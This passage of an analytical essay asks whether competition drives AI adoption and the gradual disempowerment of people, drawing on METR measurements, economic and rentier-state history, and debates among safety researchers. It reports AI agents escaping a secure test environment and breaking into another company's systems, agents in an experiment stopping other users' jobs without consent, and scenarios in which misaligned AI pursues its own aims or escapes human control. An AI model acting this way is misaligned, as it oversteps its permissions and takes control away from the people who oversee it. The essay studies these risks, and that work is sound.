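The table uses invented numbers for a firm that spends 3% of its costs on power and 60% on labour. With a 5% profit margin, such a firm can survive a rival that cuts its prices by 1.5%, but not one that cuts them by 27%. The time saving of about 3% that the Danish workers reported from using chatbots would reduce this firm's costs by at most 1.8%. On these assumptions, AI in its early years puts about as much pressure on a firm as a cheaper source of power did, but that pressure has far more room to grow. Redesigned factories eventually gained much more from electricity than they saved on power, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much more pressure AI could create.

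How soon AI could do half of a firm's labour depends on how fast it improves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this for the evaluation organisation METR using a "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involved software.

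A firm that doesn't adopt AI may therefore lose nothing this year but a great deal next year. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. Suppose a job costs £90 with human workers and £150 with AI. If the price of AI falls at that rate, the job will cost £50 with AI a year later, £40 less than with human workers. By contrast, the owner of a steam-powered factory in 1890 had decades to watch electric power improve.

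METR's measurements also show why the time horizon does not translate directly into pressure to adopt AI. A model that succeeds half the time is useful only if someone can easily tell which attempts succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that depended more on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is improving on tasks that are hard to score as well, but firms that sell judgment have more time to adopt it than firms that sell code.

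The low cost of starting to use AI can increase or reduce the pressure to adopt it. An electric factory needed a new building, while an accountant can subscribe to a chatbot today and cancel next month. Rivals can therefore adopt AI quickly and compete away each other's profits, so firms without it start losing money sooner. But an accountant who has waited can also subscribe quickly. Waiting is dangerous mainly when the hard part is reorganising the firm, because rivals who started earlier will be years ahead on that work.

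Governments may add to the pressure to adopt AI. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A government that believes this will want AI in its armed forces and may remove obstacles to building data centres, but it has no obvious reason to care whether dentists use AI. Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity suggests that even armed forces may need decades to make good use of a general-purpose technology, however much their governments fear a rival.

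### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against expecting rapid upheaval. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not trivial. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also explicitly reject technological determinism.

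*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that people who see AI spreading at record speed are confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the model makes little difference until those people change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the popular chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users because it compares a free product with social networks, which are of little use until many people join, and with services that required an invitation or a subscription. They also note that a majority of American doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

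Their most striking figure is less convincing. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In August 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that could choose the model for the user. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of non-paying users who used thinking models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Part of the barrier had been that users had to choose the model from a menu, which most of them never opened. Some obstacles to diffusion do take decades to remove, but a software company can remove others within days by changing its product.

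Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI can feel more coercive than it is. In the 1990s people could put off thinking about the internet until computers were cheaper or a connection reached their street. AI arrives on everyone's phone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use it, while others tell them they will be left behind if they don't. This fits the survey in which executives admitted investing out of fear before they understood the value. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, likewise thinks people are adopting generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable.

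However, their argument is mainly about the speed of change, and slow change does not rule out strong pressure. They say themselves that competition in legal services and scientific research is so intense that gains from AI can lead to an arms race with little value for society, much like the one between the two law firms. Their list of obstacles outside the technology, such as professional codes, malpractice liability and the regulation of medical devices, bears more directly on pressure because these rules also apply to competitors. A hospital that keeps human doctors has little to fear from a rival that is not allowed to replace its own. In a business with no such rules, such as translating advertisements, a rival is free to use AI and charge half as much.

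A government could repeal those rules if it thought they were holding the country back, so they offer less protection where states are rivals. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want to reform some of them. For example, they want to know whether drug testing could safely be faster, since AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will remove every such bottleneck, which is closer to hard determinism. A soft determinist could accept all the bottlenecks they describe and still expect competition to weaken some of them.

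Their later work gives more weight to AI's capabilities than the title might suggest. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough, leaving humans the work that nobody has defined yet. In a keynote that month, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that the normal technology framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He did not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues add that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. But if AI will do every task that people can specify, it will eventually offer many firms a much larger saving than electric power first did, even if they take decades to reorganise.

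### How far rivalry compels AI developers

The companies that build AI are under much more pressure to use it than most of their customers, because it helps them build the next model faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal Anthropic data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. A developer that kept AI out of its own research would lose most of this speedup and fall further behind its rivals each month, which is the kind of compounding disadvantage that makes Dafoe's mechanism work.

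Rivalry also affected what the public could learn. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. A company might do this to protect its lead or to avoid speeding up the whole industry, and readers cannot tell which from the redactions.

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading developer can still pause training for a while. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. After its agents escaped from a secure test environment, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It was still a leading developer in November.

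METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of how far a developer would fall behind during such a pause. If a rival's horizon doubles every 3.6 months while the developer makes no progress, the rival's horizon grows by about 7% in 11 days, more than triples in six months, and grows tenfold in a year. A developer can therefore pause for a week or two with little harm, but a year's pause could ruin it. The actual harm depends on whether rivals also slow down and how much customers care about the difference.

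OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop. Its agents had already broken into another company's systems, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new laws. It could also keep selling the models it had already released. The pauses are good evidence that rivalry does not force a leading company to keep training when its containment has failed, but they are little evidence about whether such a company would give up a profitable capability that worked as intended.

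In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several leading AI developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

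Such statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who want to build AI anyway can conveniently blame competition, and agreeing in public commits them to nothing. The request for government action is stronger evidence, since a company that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to ask for a rule that might bind it. But a leading company could also gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind.

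On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The court must decide whether the public exchange amounted to an agreement. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors, but not to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking the government to regulate AI.

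If the plaintiffs are right about the law, each developer may legally stop alone, but developers may not agree to stop together, even though a long stop would harm each of them much less if the others stopped too. The mill owners would be in the same position if a court fined them for agreeing not to buy power looms. Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the American government mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable such talks. Some of the pressure on AI developers therefore comes from competition law, which a legislature could change, although an American exemption would not bind a developer in China.

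## Does the gradual disempowerment argument survive without competition?

Even if AI developers in every country agreed to slow down together, the law let them, and no firm or state had to fear a rival, people might still lose their influence over the economy, culture and government. If they did, competition would not be the whole cause of gradual disempowerment, and agreements between rivals would not be enough to prevent it.

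Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose its influence. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either assume misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its users do not share, or end in power concentration, in which a few people keep control and the rest lose it.

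### Removing competition one layer at a time

Suppose each industry in a country has only one company and tariffs keep out foreign goods. Most of the ten pressures to adopt AI would remain, and institutions would still come to need people less. But firms that resisted AI would no longer lose out to firms that adopted it. A monopoly could keep its human managers for as long as its owners accepted lower profits.

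A cartel is less secure, because its members are still separate firms that could gain by cheating. Suppose two AI companies agree to keep people in charge of their most important decisions. Each earns 3 a year while both keep the agreement, and 1 a year after it breaks down. A company that secretly breaks it earns 5 a year until the other finds out. If *d* is the chance that the business lasts another year and *k* is the number of years before discovery, cheating pays only when

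*d*<sup>*k*</sup> < 0.5

With *d* at 0.9, a company would do better to break the agreement only if it expected to hide its cheating for at least seven years. The calculation assumes that the honest company can still retaliate, which it could not do if a short head start gave the cheater a permanent lead.

Suppose that firms compete but states do not. Firms would still replace their staff with AI to undercut each other, but governments could tax AI or insist on human judges without falling behind a foreign power. However, peace would also give states less reason to make the bargains over rights that Tilly described, because a state with no enemies needs fewer soldiers even if it has no AI.

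Finally, suppose a single world authority also runs the economy. Like Heilbroner's planning ministry, it could relax its own cost targets. AI would replace people only where officials or the public wanted it to. Officials would still compete for the top posts, but none could say that a foreign rival had left them no choice.

| Who stops competing | What still holds | What no longer holds | Who could keep people in their roles |
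|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in one country | AI saves money, and institutions need people less | Firms that resist AI go bankrupt | Owners who accept lower profits, or a government that accepts falling behind |
| States, but not firms | Firms replace staff to undercut each other | States that resist AI fall behind | Governments, through taxes and regulation |
| Both | AI is convenient and helps officials keep control | Anyone who resists AI loses out to a rival | The world authority |

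### Rulers who can do without their people

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes one danger that would remain without competition. It is named after the resource curse, the idea that oil and minerals can worsen a country's government. A ruler funded by oil gains more from guarding the wells than from educating the public. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies, which would lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people once AI did the work. Schools would then cost a government more than they returned, even if it had no foreign rival. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to automate increasingly senior jobs.

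Kulveit and colleagues also compare future governments with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. They argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income. He found signs that governments used the money to keep taxes low and to pay for internal security. But comparisons between countries can mislead. The Gulf monarchies, for example, existed before anyone found oil there.

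Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800. In 2011 they reported that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic, and some of their estimates suggested it made them more so. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen re-examined these data in 2014 and found that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only around 1980. They attributed the timing to a change in ownership, because foreign companies had taken much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. This fits the rentier argument, since oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. However, many countries in Latin America and eastern Europe became democracies after 1980 for other reasons, and few of them had much oil.

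The studies are better evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it brings down democracies. Norway was a secure democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. If the gradual disempowerment argument is right, countries like Norway will also stop serving their people. Oil is a poor test of this because Norway still taxes and employs its citizens.

Qatar is closer to a state that does not need its citizens' work. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its population and about 95% of its workforce. Citizens pay no income tax and receive generous benefits, but have little say in government. The economy depends on the foreign workers, yet they have far fewer rights, partly because employers can replace them and the state can deport them. People's welfare and power therefore do not depend only on whether the state needs their labour.

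Oil states still have to worry about revolt. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of extra spending. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of what Kulveit and colleagues wrote but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or refuse to work. If he is right, the comparison with rentier states understates the danger, because AI could replace the human police that oil states still rely on.

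### Control, convenience and culture

Officials' wish for control could become more dangerous if states stopped competing. A ruler who fears a coup may want weak or divided armed forces, but that is risky when a neighbour might invade. Stalin purged thousands of army officers in 1937 and 1938, which is one reason the Red Army fought badly against Finland soon afterwards. A ruler with no foreign enemies would not run the risk of such military failures. AI soldiers that always obeyed would remove the trade-off even where rivals remained, since an army could then be both strong and loyal.

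Institutions might also hand over decisions for convenience. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which human deliberation comes to look slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, although they keep their votes and formal authority. None of these steps requires a rival. But an institution without rivals can also decide slowly without falling behind, so this sequence is more likely to stop if someone inside the institution objects.

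Delegation does not always reduce a person's influence. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deferring to AI from being disempowered by it, and Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could give people more effective control. A mill owner who hires a good manager may get more of what he wants than he did running the mill himself. But after thirty years, he may no longer understand the accounts well enough to tell whether the manager is still good.

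Removing competition between cultures could make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues see rivalry between communities as a check on harmful customs, and a single world culture would lose that check. The check may already be weak. Mowshowitz quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as saying that there is "not exactly a reliable competitive process for cultural evolution", a worry Cowen credits to his colleague Robin Hanson.

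Davidson expects people's wealth to protect them here. AI may produce most songs, films and arguments, but people would be paying and could choose what was good for them. People who made bad choices would visibly do worse, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what consumers want, and that people with hardly any money can already influence the very rich through social media. Davidson's safeguard is also a form of competition, for status. It works only while people live in different enough ways to compare the results, so it would fail if nearly everyone adopted the same harmful habit at once.

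### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

Davidson's main economic objection is that people can lose their wages and still have an income. If people own the AI, they receive what it earns, and they can have AI invest the money for them. He sees no reason why competition would push owners to let AI own property.

Most people can end up worse off even if all income still goes to people. For example, a country of 100 people might have a total income of 100, with 60 paid in wages that everyone shares equally and 40 going to the owners of capital. If ten people own 90% of the capital, the other 90 receive 54 in wages and 4 from capital, or 58 in all. If AI then replaces every worker and triples the country's income, and all of it goes to the owners of capital, the 90 receive 30, down from 58, while the ten receive 270.

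A tax of just over 10% on the ten would make up what the 90 have lost. The country can easily afford it, but the 90 can no longer strike, so whether the ten pay depends on who controls the government. Kulveit made the related point, in reply to Davidson, that taxes and property rights both depend on the state to enforce them, so people without wages have more to lose if the state turns against them. Someone whose savings disappear today can usually still work. These are good reasons to think most people could lose what they own, but they suggest it would go to other people.

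For everyone to lose control, the people running the leading states and AI companies would have to lose it too. Davidson doubts that they would let this happen, because there are few of them, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI could warn them. He also tried to construct the best case against his own view, in which about 20 leading AI companies and several groups of countries compete. People gain an advantage over each other by using AI that partly pursues its own aims, and they adopt beliefs that justify using it. States cannot agree to stop because none will let a foreign AI inspect its training data and code.

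He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still guessed that if people solved alignment, everyone losing control would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He did not calculate this figure, but his case is informative because almost every step in it involves competition.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had a similar dispute over *Gradual Disempowerment* with its authors. One author proposed a model with two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The author expected that if only the more powerful team survived, it would be Team A, and its people would no longer be in power.

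Greenblatt replied that B would hardly be weaker if its AI was aligned, because the AI could seek power in the same way as A's and let B's people decide later how to use it. If alignment was not yet solved, B would have to spend time on it. In his rough example, B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and the team in front wins everything. B spends a month on alignment, which works half the time. B then wins with its people in charge in one case in six (2/6 × 1/2), instead of one in two. That is a large reduction, but Greenblatt thought B would have to accept it only once.

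He took the authors to believe that the losses from keeping people in charge would continue. If keeping people in charge cuts team B's output by 10% once, B can stay at 90% of team A's strength. If it instead cuts B's growth from 30% a year to 20% while A keeps growing at 30%, B will have about a fifth of A's strength after 20 years. Without team A, B's people could stay in charge in either case, so this version of the argument fails if competition ends.

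Mowshowitz relies on competition in much the same way. He imagines that every person, company and government has a powerful AI that obeys only them. Each must then put its AI in charge or lose to others that do. He concludes that people can keep their influence only by acting together, and he expects this to be even harder than agreeing to pause AI development.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that aligned AI would not remove the pressure to disempower the public. He expects competition to force any party that wins power to do so. But two of his other reasons would apply without foreign rivals. If 30 or 40% of people had no work, they would have time to protest, and he thinks the state would have to restrict them or collapse. And if everyone lived on a fixed amount of public money, each group would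 gain by weakening the others' claims, though he admits that people might instead campaign together to increase the total.

Both reasons explain how a government could come to suppress most of its people, but not how its leaders would lose power. To explain how leaders could lose power, Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy, which owned the land but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth, and to kings who became figureheads. He concedes that he has no conclusive account of how people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth. The aristocrats and kings also lost out to other people. As a reader of Davidson's essay objected, English kings gave up much of their power only after Parliament beheaded one and overthrew another.

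Kulveit used the monarchy to make a different point, that AI could serve an institution instead of the people who nominally run it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has little say in how it is collected or spent. If a government's AI serves the state in general, officials may likewise end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves one person, such as the president, a republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the problem and change the AI's instructions. They might have made those instructions very hard to change to stop any one faction from taking over. In that case, even a world government with no rivals could lose control.

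A sole ruler could also choose to leave everything to AI. Another co-author suggested that leaders might accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI act freely. The co-author expected such deals to pressure other leaders to do the same, but a ruler with no rivals might accept one because he did not care what happened after his death.

Most people could therefore lose their influence without any competition between firms or states, provided that the people in power no longer needed them and they had no other source of influence. For everyone to lose influence, the people in power would have to lose theirs too. Competition could force them to give up control, AI could be misaligned, or they could give up control by mistake or by choice. Of these, only competition would remove leaders who had reliable AI, understood the danger and wanted to stay in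 power.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested the effect of removing competition on a small scale, since nobody can do this to a whole society. They gave AI agents tasks in which several users wanted a share of something scarce, such as a clinic's appointments. In some runs one agent, the coordinator, acted for all the users. In others each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings.

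In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could send messages and 7% if they could not. Larger teams often did less. When teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on some other models repeatedly stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement.

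New instructions or rules also improved results without a coordinator. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. The success rate of separate Opus 5 agents rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator without those instructions. In another setting, agents placed group orders before reading each other's messages. When a rule made them read the messages first, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without the rule.

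The experiment shows that agents can produce a poor result for a group even when each is trying to help its own user. It is much weaker evidence on whether a single authority would be good for people. The coordinator had no interests of its own and received everyone's requests, and in the computing test the researchers scored it on the total value of the work, not on whether each user got a fair share. The experiment also left out the competitive pressure that matters most to the gradual disempowerment argument, because no agent could go bankrupt and no user could gain an advantage by giving an agent more freedom. It does suggest that people may be able to coordinate through shared rules while keeping their own agents.

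### What ending competition would put at risk

Competition sometimes benefits people. Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy spread because states that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger economies and armies. If so, competition rewards states for treating people well while their economies and armies depend on human work, but may reward neglect once AI can do that work. Forming a world government too early would remove a reason to treat people well, but if it formed too late, the states it inherited might no longer respond to their citizens.

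A world authority would also leave people nowhere to go. Merchants could no longer bargain by threatening to move their wealth, as they did in the Dutch Republic. People under a bad government today can sometimes leave, and can point to a neighbouring country that does better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair point that neither concentrated nor widely shared AI is automatically safe, and that concentration alone does not prove that people will be permanently disempowered. One must also explain why nobody could correct the situation. A single authority would remove corrections from outside, so people would depend entirely on elections, courts and protest.

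States can limit competition without ending it. For example, they could agree that people must make the final decision to use force and allow inspections to verify compliance, while still competing in trade. This would remove the advantage of abandoning that safeguard without giving anyone power over the whole world. As with the cartel, the agreement would hold only if inspectors could discover cheating before it gave the cheater a decisive lead.

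More competition may even help in some cases. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes that governments require AI developers to let outside companies adjust their models. These companies could then compete to offer AI that serves its users' interests, without developers having to release the models to everyone. People who distrusted one company's version could switch to another, but not if a monopoly or a world authority provided the only one.
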